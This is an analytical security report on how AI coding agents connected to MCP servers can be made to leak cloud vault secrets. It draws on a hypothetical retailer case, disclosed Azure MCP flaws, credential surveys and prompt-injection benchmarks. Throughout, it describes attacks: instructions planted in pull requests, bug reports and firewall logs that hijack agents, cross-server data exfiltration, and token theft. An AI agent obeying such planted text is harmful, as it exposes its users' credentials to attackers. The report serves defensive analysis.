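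Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the user, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Checking file names wouldn't have solved this, because users had good reasons to name files in other directories and the billing file wasn't the only sensitive one. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

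Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant access to it. The user would then have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the billing file's name alone would have been useless.

The retailer's agent is in the same position as the compiler. The contractor can't read the vault, but the agent can, and his text causes it to do so. This fits the definition in *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), which requires only that a deputy uses a privilege because of a request from someone who lacks it.

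*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which the person without permission is the agent's own signed-in user. In its example, an employee who may not open the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent fetches the figures with its own higher permissions. The remedy is for the agent to act with the user's permissions. That wouldn't help the retailer, whose agent already does so. (The MCP documentation has a narrower use of the term too. Model Context Protocol (2025) applies it to servers that pass sign-ins on to another company's service, where an attacker can obtain an authorization code without proper consent.)

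An agent is also harder to repair than the compiler. Tymshare's programmers knew which parts of the compiler wrote statistics and debugging output, so they could attach the right authority to each. A model has no separate parts for the developer's wishes and the contractor's. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that a model's decisions are probabilistic, that its authority may come through a chain of people and services, and that the hostile request arrives inside a document.

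Capabilities would still limit the damage. If the developer's request came with capabilities for only the two test secrets, the agent couldn't read the live connection string even if the contractor's text named it. But the text could still make the agent misuse the test secrets.

### Instructions and data in the context

Developers mark outside text and train models to give it less weight so that the models won't follow commands in it. The retailer's leak begins when the model follows such a command anyway.

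Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that such measures can ever make the separation complete. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead. In remarks reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC's David C concludes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

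This boundary is weak, but it matters because it is often the only one that takes the purpose of a call into account. The vault has no information about the code review, but the model has both the developer's request and the contractor's text, so it could detect that a review of shipping costs doesn't need the customer database. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) concludes that agent frameworks rely on "the least trustworthy component in the system", the model, to control the use of authority.

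MCP doesn't enforce the boundary either. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to systems that use the protocol, therefore recommends that the host isolate outside text.

### The user's authority and the agent's

Companies give each person a separate account so that one person can't use another's permissions. This boundary fails when an agent's tools run under the account of the person who started the agent.

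Microsoft says the local version of Azure's MCP server is strictly for developers inside the organization. The restriction is meant to keep outsiders from using the server directly. But an outside contractor can get around it by planting instructions in text that a developer's agent fetches. If the agent follows them, it makes the calls to the server for him.

The developer logs in for her own work, and the server reuses that session as an ambient credential, so nobody decides whether a particular task should have it. The server can also use the wrong account by accident. Microsoft lists "using an unintended account when multiple accounts are signed in" among the common causes of permission errors. These errors appear only when the account has too few permissions for the task, so a developer may not notice that the server is using an account with too many. A Microsoft setting makes the server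 ask which account to use, but the agent can then use all of that account's permissions.

Protecting the credential from theft wouldn't close this gap, because the retailer's server rightfully holds the developer's token and the contractor doesn't need to steal it. *Proof-of-Continuity* points out that possession-based systems let whoever holds a token use every privilege in it, whether or not the use follows from the original request.

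A server with its own managed identity doesn't borrow the developer's permissions, but its own may be broader. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) says that MCP tools often hold more ambient authority than they need. If the server doesn't check who is asking, it can also recreate the salary problem by giving users data they couldn't open themselves. An agent should therefore have no more access than its user has and no more than the task requires, but signing in as the user enforces only the first limit.

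### One secret and the rest of the vault

Companies divide secrets among vaults so that one application can't read another's. Microsoft's *Provide access to Key Vault keys, certificates, and secrets* recommends a separate vault for each application in each environment, such as development or production, with roles that cover the whole vault. It advises against roles for individual secrets, except where applications must share a secret. The older access policies can't be limited to individual secrets, according to Microsoft's migration guide.

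According to Microsoft, roles on individual secrets don't fully separate teams that share a vault. Managing the vault's network rules, monitoring and contents requires permissions for the whole vault, and those permissions would expose one team's information to another team's operators.

The advice suits an ordinary application, whose code normally requests the same few secrets each time it runs. It may have permission to read 40 secrets and use only two, but it won't request the other 38 unless someone changes or hijacks the code. An agent's requests depend on what it has just read, so a planted instruction can make it request and leak any secret it has permission to read, including those it doesn't normally use.

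The permission can also cover more than its name suggests. Azure's Key Vault Secrets User role lets its holder read secrets, including the secret portion of a certificate with its private key. An administrator who assigns the role so that an agent can fetch one password may also be giving it the private keys of the website certificates in that vault. If an administrator assigns a role for a whole subscription, it also applies to vaults the company creates there later.

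The retailer kept test and live secrets in the same vault, against Microsoft's advice. Separate vaults would have been better, but they wouldn't have stopped the contractor, because the agent signs in as the senior developer, who needs access to both for her work. Separating the secrets protects against this attack only if the agent's identity can't open the live vault.

### MCP servers that share a context

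Under the MCP specification, the host keeps the full conversation, and servers shouldn't be able to "see into" other servers (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026). These rules are meant to stop a bug-report server from reading a vault server's results directly.

The model can bypass the rules that separate servers by copying a value from one server's result, which is in the shared context, into the input for another. The code server receives the connection string in an ordinary request to post a comment, so it doesn't need access to the vault server.

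In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) consider an attacker who controls one connected server or plants content in data that a server retrieves. The attacker can use one server's responses to trigger calls to a second server, then send the second server's data out through the first. Maloyan and Namiot treat this as a flaw in MCP's design.

The paper's claim that the specification "does not define isolation boundaries between servers" is too strong, because the first revision already included a rule against servers seeing into other servers (Model Context Protocol, 2024). But that rule limits what a server can receive from the host, not what the model does with text from several servers, which is what the paper's attack exploits.

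Maloyan and Namiot accept that there is a good reason for the missing isolation. A user may want an agent to read a settings file through one server and then query a database through another, and full isolation would prevent it. They measured the cost at three levels:

| Rule for data passing between servers | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 94.2% |
| Allowed after the user approves | 87.4% |
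| Never allowed | 61.8% |

Full isolation also cut successful attacks sharply, but agents completed about a third fewer tasks, which a company may not accept. Maloyan and Namiot want data to cross between servers only with the user's explicit consent, but they don't argue that MCP should always isolate servers.

The exact percentages may not carry over to vaults. The experiments used servers for files, code, databases and messaging, with models that are now old, and the paper doesn't describe the tasks behind these figures. Strict isolation could well block more legitimate work on a vault server, since passwords are usually fetched for use elsewhere. The retailer's agent has to take a test password from the vault and use it with the test database. If the database tool is on another server, strict isolation blocks that step along with the theft.

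Isolating servers from each other also doesn't prevent leaks between tools on the same server. For example, an agent can copy a secret from Key Vault into Azure Storage using only Azure's MCP server. Microsoft documents how to run these two sets of tools as separate servers, but presents this as a way to organize the tools. The separate servers would still share a host and, by default, probably the same sign-in.

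The July 2026 revision of MCP deprecates sampling, which lets a server send prompts to the host's model (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Maloyan and Namiot criticize sampling because the host may present the server's prompt as if it came from the user. Servers can now make such requests only in reply to a call from the client. None of the changes listed in *Key Changes* stops a model from passing one server's data to another through ordinary tool calls.

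### Reading and harm

The "Read Only" label guards against unwanted changes, not disclosure, so a tool that returns a password can carry it.

A read-only label can even make a leak easier. Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) say a host might, for example, skip the confirmation dialog for a tool marked as read-only. By default, the protocol treats an unlabeled tool as one that may change or destroy data. A host that follows this guidance could therefore require confirmation for an unlabeled vault tool but not for one correctly labeled as read-only. Microsoft's server avoids this problem because it has a separate consent requirement, but other vault servers may not have one.

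The maintainers warn that a malicious server can supply false labels, and they recommend network controls or sandboxing where a company needs guaranteed security. In March 2026 a standard label for secrets was only a proposal, and it isn't among the changes listed for the July revision.

Azure's own roles provide a better boundary because the Key Vault Reader role lets users read the names and properties of secrets but not their values.

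### Is the protocol or the deployment at fault?

Maloyan and Namiot argue that these weaknesses are architectural, because fixing bugs in individual servers doesn't isolate the servers from one another. A defender of MCP could reply that the protocol is sound but companies deploy it carelessly.

Some MCP servers are deployed carelessly, though the retailer's leak doesn't depend on such mistakes. Akamai, a security company, examined about 300 official MCP servers and reported flaws in three. Apache Doris's server let attackers insert their own database commands, and the servers for Apache Pinot and Alibaba RDS could accept requests without authentication. Akamai notes that MCP leaves developers to decide how clients authenticate and what privileges a server has.

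It is fairer to judge the defence by the duties in the Model Context Protocol specification (2025). Users must understand and explicitly consent to all data access and operations, and hosts must get explicit consent before exposing user data to servers. The 2026 architecture document makes the host responsible for enforcing consent requirements and security policies, and clients responsible for maintaining boundaries between servers.

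The retailer's host fell short of this standard because it gave the connection string to the code server without the developer's knowledge. If she had turned on automatic approval, the host's maker could say that she had consented in advance, but not that she had understood an operation she didn't know was coming.

A stricter host might therefore have prevented the leak under the existing protocol. Maloyan and Namiot's work partly supports this. They tested their proposed extension, which includes the consent rule for data passing between servers, by adding client-side software, so a host could adopt that rule without waiting for a protocol revision. The same kinds of attack also succeeded, though less often, when they connected the tools without MCP, so the protocol can't be the whole cause.

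The MCP specification assigns the host a duty but provides little help in carrying it out. The host can identify which server sent each result, but it can't always trace where the model got a value used in a later call. Searching for an exact copy of a password would catch some leaks but miss those where the model had encoded or split the password.

MCP also makes risky combinations easier to create, as its maintainers acknowledge. Errico and colleagues point out that engineers used to review a connection between two systems before building it, but a product manager can now connect an agent to a data warehouse, email and customer support without that review.

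The July revision may leave developers and platform operators responsible for even more. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes it as moving critical security responsibilities to them from the protocol.

The Model Context Protocol could require hosts to control data that passes between servers, which would help customers who can't change their host's code. The agent's identity could still read the same secrets, because the retailer sets those permissions in the vault.

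## Can vault secrets leak without a call to the vault server?

They can. A vault checks the caller's identity, so anyone who obtains an identity with permission to read secrets can request them through software other than the vault server.

Suppose the retailer reacts to the contractor's attack by restricting its vault server. The server now offers only the tool that lists secrets, and the host asks the developer to approve every call. An attacker who steals the token the server uses to sign in can use it to call the vault from his own program. The vault returns the values of all 40 secrets, because the restrictions exist only in the server and the host. The limits the retailer set in the vault still apply, such as the identity's role and any rule about which networks may connect.

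The token will probably expire within a day, but reading 40 secrets takes far less time than that.

### Server-side request forgery

Many servers fetch data from an address that a caller supplies. In a server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker supplies an address that the server shouldn't contact. Because the server sends the request from inside the company's network, the request may reach a system that would have refused a connection from the attacker.

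In a cloud, a forged request may reach the metadata service, which gives each virtual machine information about itself. A program with a managed identity can get its sign-in token there. The service responds only to requests from the machine itself, but a forged request gets through because the MCP server sends it from that machine. If the server passes the response back, the attacker may receive the token. Cloud providers have made this harder, for example by requiring a header that many forged requests lack. A server can also leak its token by attaching it to a request to the attacker's address.

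On 10 March 2026, Microsoft disclosed an SSRF flaw in the Azure MCP Server (CVE-2026-26118). The official record, MITRE's *Azure MCP Server Tools Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026), describes a flaw that "allows an authorized attacker to elevate privileges over a network". Microsoft rated its severity as high, at 8.8 out of 10. An attacker needs only low privileges and no action from another user. Microsoft fixed the flaw in versions 1.0.2 and 2.0.0-beta.17. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation when it assessed the flaw that month.

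The record doesn't mention vaults or stolen tokens, but the security company SentinelOne says in *CVE-2026-26118* that a forged request could reach Azure's metadata endpoints and would inherit the trust given to the server. This is plausible for an SSRF flaw, but it is a vendor's interpretation. Even with a stolen token, the attacker could read a vault only if the server's identity had permission to.

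It is also unclear from the official description whether planted text could have triggered the flaw. An agent with access to the server is an authorized caller, so an attacker might have been able to make the agent supply the address.

### A separate flaw that let attackers run code

In *MCPwned* (2026), Token Security researcher Ariel Simon describes a way he found to run his own code on a machine hosting the Azure MCP Server and take the server's Azure credentials. The attacker needed a network connection to the server but no account, because the server didn't check who was calling. The server also used one identity for all its clients. Simon expects such an identity to have broad permissions, since it has to serve everyone who uses the server, from developers to administrators. Some companies will have restricted those permissions, but he doesn't measure how many.

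Simon first asked a language model to make the malicious request. The model was slow and didn't always do what he wanted, so he wrote a program that sent the request to the server directly. Measures that make a model less likely to follow planted text wouldn't have stopped this program. An approval prompt in the host wouldn't have either, because the attack no longer involved a host.

An attacker who controls a server can also send false results to its other clients. Simon suggests that these results could contain instructions for the clients' agents, but doesn't report testing this.

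Microsoft removed the tool Simon had used and the server's old type of network connection. A few weeks later, it released a version that requires callers to sign in and acts with their permissions. Simon considers the latest version safe.

Simon's finding and CVE-2026-26118 are probably two separate flaws, though some websites treat them as one. PolicyLayer's *Azure MCP Server* describes his attack under that CVE number. Simon's own description gives no CVE number and involves an attacker without an account who runs code on the server, while the official record describes an authorized attacker and a forged request. PolicyLayer notices the disagreement about accounts but treats it as an ambiguity that Microsoft's fix resolved. A company that relies on the merged version might think that requiring a sign-in protects it from CVE-2026-26118, when the official description assumes an attacker who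 already has access.

A third report, Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Microsoft Azure MCP AzureCliService Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), describes a flaw that Alfredo Oliveira and David Fiser of Trend Research found in a component that runs Azure's command-line tool. The flaw also lets an attacker without an account run code. Zero Day Initiative scored it 9.8, but Microsoft, which received the report in September 2025, rated it "Moderate" the next month. Simon's attack also involved the command-line tool, but he couldn't inject commands into it and used another method. The advisory gives no CVE number to show whether the two findings overlap.

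### The record of CVE-2026-32211

On 2 April 2026, Microsoft disclosed CVE-2026-32211 ("Azure MCP Server Information Disclosure Vulnerability"). A critical function didn't require authentication, so an attacker without an account could obtain information over a network. The description doesn't specify what information, and CISA again listed no known exploitation.

As of 25 September, CIRCL's *CVE-2026-32211 (GCVE-0-2026-32211)* (2026) lists the affected product as Azure Web Apps, Microsoft's service for hosting web applications, and marks the flaw as existing only in a hosted service. The record's title suggests a risk to anyone running the Azure MCP Server, but the record lists no version for customers to install and gives no sign that the flaw affects a copy of the server on a developer's own computer.

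Microsoft scored the flaw 9.1, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. The scores differ only because Microsoft assumed that an attacker could seriously alter data, whereas the database assumed that no data could be altered. The lower score fits the flaw's description better, since the description mentions only disclosure. The distinction matters less for a vault, because a disclosed secret may let the attacker alter data in another system.

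| Finding | Type of flaw | Does the attacker need access first? | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-26118 | Server-side request forgery | Yes, with low privileges | 8.8 |
| Token Security | Running code on the server | Only a network connection | Not given |
| Zero Day Initiative | Command injection | Only a network connection | 9.8 |
| CVE-2026-32211 | Missing authentication | Only a network connection | 9.1 or 7.5 |

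### Credentials in configuration files

An attacker who can read a file containing the server's credentials doesn't need a flaw in the server. MCP hosts use configuration files that list the servers to start and often include the credentials each one needs. For a vault server, this may be the token or password that opens the vault. The entries for other servers may contain a database password or API key that the company also keeps in its vault, and an attacker can use that copy without contacting the vault.

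*Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, lists several ways other people can get at these files. A flaw in unrelated software may let an attacker read any file on the computer. On a shared machine, other users may be able to open the files themselves. A backup program may also copy them to cloud storage, where the copies need protection too.

Developers also publish these files by accident. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* describes a September 2026 report by Hush Security on about 82,000 configuration files from public GitHub repositories. The researchers searched for the file names that major coding agents use, then examined every credential slot, meaning a setting or header where a credential belongs. They found an actual value in 12% of the slots. The others were empty or held something else, such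 as a placeholder or a reference to a secrets manager.

The 12% is a share of slots, so it doesn't measure the share of files or companies that exposed a credential. Hush treats its figures as lower bounds because GitHub's search leaves out some files and limits the results of each query. Hush never tried to sign in with the values, and some may no longer work. When a value had no recognizable format, the researchers used clues such as its length and randomness to judge whether it was a credential.

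Such values made up 55% of the hardcoded secrets, and more than half of them were tokens for companies' internal MCP servers. A scanner that looks only for the known formats of large providers would miss all of these. Hush also found that 24% of the hardcoded credentials were of types that give broad access and never expire by design.

Git keeps earlier versions of a file, so deleting a credential from the file doesn't remove it from the history. Hush checked up to seven earlier versions of each of 7,681 files. In 243 files, about 3%, someone had deleted a secret that anyone could still read in the history.

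### Why the surveys can't be combined

Several other companies have published figures that seem to measure the same problem. Astrix Security examined more than 5,200 public repositories containing MCP servers. *Astrix researchers uncover credential risk in the majority of MCP servers* reports that 88% of the servers require credentials and 53% rely on long-lived API keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access without sharing a password.

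Trend Micro studied MCP configuration files, reportedly for about 19,000 servers. In *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, it says it found all the bad habits it had seen earlier in other software projects, such as storing credentials in plain settings files or in the packaged images used to deploy software. GitGuardian's count of hardcoded secrets, by contrast, covers all public GitHub commits from 2024, and most of those probably have nothing to do with MCP.

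| Company | Sample | What it examined |
|---|---|---|
| Hush Security | About 82,000 public configuration files | Whether each credential slot contains an actual value |
| Astrix Security | Over 5,200 public server repositories | What kind of credential each server uses |
| Trend Micro | Reportedly about 19,000 servers | How configuration files handle credentials |
| GitGuardian | Public GitHub commits from 2024 | How many hardcoded secrets they contain |

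We can't add these figures because the samples may overlap. If a developer published an MCP server in 2024 with a real key in its configuration file, all four companies could have counted that project.

The figures can't be ranked either, because they measure different things. A server can rely on a long-lived key (Astrix's 53%) without anyone having published one (Hush's 12%). Astrix also found that 79% of API keys reach the server through environment variables. A company can fill such a variable from its vault when the server starts, so this figure doesn't measure leaks. All four companies also sell security products, and each chose the measure it reported.

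These figures don't show how many of the credentials open a vault, but the surveys do show that developers often keep working credentials where a vault can't protect them. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* describes a tool from Astrix that fetches a server's secrets from a vault when the server starts, so the configuration file doesn't have to contain them. The tool still needs an identity that can open the vault. Storing that identity's password in the same file makes things worse, because anyone who reads the file may then be able to open the whole vault.

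### Credentials on a developer's machine

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that coding agents run commands with the user's own permissions. Planted text that makes an agent run a program can therefore give the attacker the developer's ambient credentials. At the retailer, such a program could use the senior developer's open Azure session to read the vault directly. The consent prompt on the vault server's reading tool would not appear, because the program would not call that tool.

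Tenet Security's attack through false Sentry error reports shows that agents will run such programs. In *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), Tenet reports more than 100 successful attacks in controlled tests, involving organizations that ranged from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers.

Tenet's figure of 2,388 exposed organizations is based on weaker evidence, because it counts only published identifiers. For the attack to work, a developer at the organization must also connect an agent to Sentry, ask it to fix errors and let it run commands.

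The claims about stolen credentials also go further than the test. Tenet writes that one false report puts AWS keys, GitHub tokens and other credentials "within an attacker's reach". Code with a developer's privileges can read such credentials if they are on the machine. To get into a vault, the attacker would need an AWS key with permission to read secrets, or a similar credential for another cloud.

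Tenet extended the work in August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*. When Cloudflare's firewall blocks a malicious request, it copies the request word for word into its log. An agent reviewing the log then reads the attacker's text. In Tenet's demonstration, the agent changed the company's domain settings so that web traffic and email went to the attacker. The attack succeeded nine times out of ten against Claude Code in Cloudflare's recommended setup.

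The agent didn't have to reveal a credential for this, because it already had permission to change the settings. But Tenet says an attacker can also leave a back door in the agent's configuration, memory or tools and use it to steal credentials later. If so, replacing the secrets once may not be enough, since the back door could give the attacker the new ones.

### Credentials on a build runner

A build runner is a machine that runs automated jobs, such as testing a proposed code change. Companies give it the credentials for each job, sometimes by copying them from a vault when the job starts. Any program that can read the job's environment can then take those copies.

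Aonan Guan's attacks on three agents in GitHub Actions took credentials from this kind of environment. His own account, Guan (2026), *Comment and Control*, reports that GitHub Copilot's filter hid sensitive values only from the commands that Copilot ran. An MCP server on the same machine kept its full environment, and the attack took all four credentials from that server's process. A vault server that keeps its sign-in credential in its environment could leak it in the same way, even if the company has removed that credential from the agent's environment.

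Guan also notes that, by default, GitHub doesn't give secrets to a job when the pull request comes from a fork, a copy of the project that an outsider can make. An outsider's pull request can therefore expose secrets only where the maintainers have changed this default. Guan says that some projects have changed it but doesn't say how many.

Guan infers, but did not test, that an attacker could also take any other secret that a project's maintainers supply to the runner. This follows fairly directly from how he obtained the first ones. He also expects the pattern to work on agents in chat programs, email and deployment systems. This is less certain, because those agents may not be able to run commands or may keep their credentials on another machine.

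Anthropic paid Guan a $100 reward and said its agent "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Anthropic also blocked the command Guan had used. Guan replied that another command gives the same result, and recommended allowing an agent only the tools it needs.

Later tests support his doubts about blocking one command at a time. Elad Meged of Novee Security, which uses AI agents to test its customers' security, attacked the public repositories of three vendors in their default configurations. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports that Anthropic's pipeline leaked secrets. Anthropic fixed each flaw Meged reported, and each time he found another. In the last round, he says, he recovered secrets without connecting to a server of his own, writing anything or leaving a trace in the logs.

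In Google's case, the software didn't enforce a restriction the operator had set. Google's advisory has the maximum severity score of 10.0. These attacks are stronger evidence than a demonstration in a test project because Meged attacked repositories the vendors were using.

If a build job receives copies of two secrets, an attacker who compromises the runner can steal those two. If the runner instead has a managed identity with access to the vault, it has no stored password to steal, but a malicious program on it can request a token from the metadata service, just as a legitimate job would. The program can then use the token to read every secret the identity has permission to read.

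## How often do these attacks work, and how far do filters help?

Unlike stealing a credential from a file or a build runner, planting instructions in a pull request works only if the model follows them. Published success rates for planted instructions range from over 70% for an older model to 0.2% for a recent one. The tests differ too much to treat the whole difference as progress, and none of them measured how often secrets leak from a vault.

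### Tests with MCP servers

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured tool poisoning, where an attacker plants instructions in a tool's description. They took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and wrote 1,348 test cases, partly with language models. In each case, they added a tool with a malicious description to the model's tool list and gave the model an ordinary request. An attack succeeded if the model used one of the server's legitimate tools to carry out the planted instructions, such as reading a private login key or sending an email to the wrong address.

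On average, 36.5% of the attacks succeeded across 20 model settings. The highest rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Models almost never recognized an attack and refused. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did so most often, refused in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually carried on with the user's request.

Attacks that changed an input in a tool call the user wanted worked 46.7% of the time, more often than attacks that made the model call an unrelated tool. If an agent already copies secrets from a vault to storage, an attacker may only have to change the destination.

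Newer models have replaced all the models tested. The rates are also a poor guide to the case of the retailer's contractor, whose text arrives in a tool result. When Wang and colleagues moved attack texts written for tool results into tool descriptions, almost none worked, so a rate measured for one route may be badly wrong for the other.

Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are also superseded models. They report that 26.4% of attacks succeeded when the tools were connected directly and 52.8% when connected through MCP. These totals may not be comparable, because one type of attack exists only with MCP. Instructions planted in retrieved content, the type closest to the contractor's attack, succeeded 31.2% of the time with direct connections and 47.8% with MCP.

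The paper's proposed extension to MCP asks the user before data passes between servers and requires servers to prove their identity and permitted functions with signed certificates. It reduced the overall attack success rate to 12.4%, but that figure may describe a stricter version than the one the paper recommends. For attacks that cross from one server to another, the paper reports a success rate of 8.7% with the extension, which is exactly its figure for forbidding all data transfers between servers. Asking the user, the extension's default, gave 31.7%.

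Certificates can't stop a legitimate server from retrieving text from untrusted sources, and 18.4% of attacks through retrieved content still worked. Maloyan and Namiot didn't test attackers who had adapted to the extension, and they assumed that users read each permission request carefully.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, tested tools instead of models. Their program gives a language model only the names, descriptions and input formats of a server's tools. The model infers where each tool's data probably comes from and whether an outsider could write it. They ran the program on 177 tools from 20 popular servers, which included those for GitHub, Sentry and Slack but no vault server. Their tests of the tools confirmed that 95 could pass an attacker's instructions to a model, and the program had found 94 of those.

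The program flagged 143 tools. Some of the other 49 may be false alarms, but the team couldn't safely test every tool. According to their source code, 132 of the flagged tools (92.3%) did nothing to clean outside text before returning it. This figure measures how easily planted text can reach a model, not how often a model follows it. A company could use the method, at an average cost of $1.65 per server, to check which servers might bring strangers' text into the same context as its vault server.

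### Results for newer models

*MCPTox* and *Breaking the Protocol* used attacks that researchers prepared in advance. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

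In July 2026, Anthropic published results for newer models in the system card for Claude Opus 5 (a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model). Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these figures:

| Model | Success on one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not quoted | 2.6% |
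| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Not quoted | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Not quoted | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not quoted | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not quoted | 20.8% |

The security firm Gray Swan ran this test, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, so the figures don't come only from Anthropic's own testing. But Anthropic chose to publish them, and its model performed best. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since July.

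The Decoder also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. That is a strong result, but if the scenarios were a random sample, up to about 2.3% of all such scenarios could still be vulnerable, at the 95% confidence level.

Results also depend heavily on the test and the setting. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the competition, but 4.7% of the time in a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding environment, while a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. A company that connects a vault server to a code reviewer would need a success rate measured on that combination.

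### From a followed instruction to a leaked secret

We can write the chance of a leak as a product of its four steps, in which each factor assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

**P(leak) = P(text arrives) × P(model follows it) × P(secret released) × P(exit open)**

Most tests estimate only the second factor. *MCPTox*, for example, counts a call that would read a private key as a success even if the key never leaves the machine.

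Maloyan and Namiot measured part of the gap. In attacks that used prompts sent by a server (sampling), they recorded both how often an attack succeeded and how often sensitive data got out:

| Model | Attack succeeded | Data got out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 42.1% |
| GPT-4o | 71.4% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.1% | 61.2% |

Between 15% and 28% of the successful attacks therefore failed to get data out. We can't assume the same failure rate for vaults, because the last two factors depend mostly on how a company has set up its systems. At the retailer, the developer can read every secret and the agent can post comments, so both factors are close to 1 and the model's resistance is almost the only protection. If the agent's identity couldn't read the live connection string, the third factor would be zero for that secret, even if the model followed every planted instruction.

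In one demonstration, Zhang and colleagues put dummy credentials in a browser and asked an agent to summarize a web page. The agent followed instructions in the page and used a single tool, which runs code in the browser, to read the credentials and send them to a remote server.

Secrets can also leak without any planted text. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the code of 10,655 MCP servers and found that 12.4% had a path by which credentials or personal data could reach a log, the model's context or another outside destination. The study looked for possible paths, not actual leaks. A model that resists every injection would still receive whatever such a server returns.

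### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that every attempt fails. At p = 1%, 100 attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success. At p = 0.1%, 100 attempts give about 10%, and the attacker needs almost 700 for a 50% chance.

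Several published tests report both a first-attempt rate and a rate after many attempts, so we can check the formula against them:

| Model and test | First attempt | After more attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
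| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |

The formula predicts too many successes every time, and the error is largest after many attempts. A likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks never succeed against half of all targets and succeed 2% of the time against the other half. The average success rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts on each target, only about 43% of targets have been breached, compared with the 63% that the formula predicts. Further attempts help only against the vulnerable half, where they work faster than the average suggests, and a company usually doesn't know which half it is in.

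Attempts also affect one another. The contractor can read the agent's comments, learn from each failure and improve his text, which raises his success rate. The developer may notice a strange pull request and block him, which ends the attempts. Attacks on different companies that use the same model aren't independent either, because a text that works at one will probably work at others. The formula shows how fast a small risk can grow, but a company can't use it to calculate its actual risk.

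### Spotlighting and injection classifiers

Companies can lower the rate per attempt by changing how outside text reaches the model or by checking it separately.

Spotlighting, which was missing from the tool in Manifold's Azure DevOps attack, marks outside text. The software can put markers around the text or change it throughout, for example by replacing every space with an unusual character. Trusted instructions tell the model to treat marked text as information and not to follow commands in it. Marking the text throughout makes it harder for an attacker to fake the end of the outside text and the start of the user's instructions. But like any other marker in the context, these don't work if the model ignores them.

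Microsoft's guide to this risk, *MCP06*, recommends tagging all tool results as untrusted but gives no measured success rates. Maloyan and Namiot tested a related measure, an instruction never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation. It reduced the success rate of cross-server attacks from 61.3% to 47.2%. They didn't mark any text, so this wasn't a test of spotlighting, but the result suggests that instructions alone give limited protection.

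An injection classifier is a separate program that checks whether text contains an attack. Microsoft offers one called Prompt Shields and recommends using it to scan tool results before they reach the model and to check proposed tool calls against the user's request. The second check excludes the retrieved text, so planted instructions can't influence it directly. At the retailer, it would compare a request to review a change to shipping costs with a proposed call to read the live customer database's connection string, and it might block the call.

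Microsoft recommends this second check before "high-impact" calls. Its examples are writes, deletions, executions, exports and external notifications, but not reading a secret. Companies should add secret reads to the list, because otherwise the secret enters the model's context and they have to rely on blocking it before it leaves. Microsoft writes that this kind of attack "cannot be eliminated at the model layer alone".

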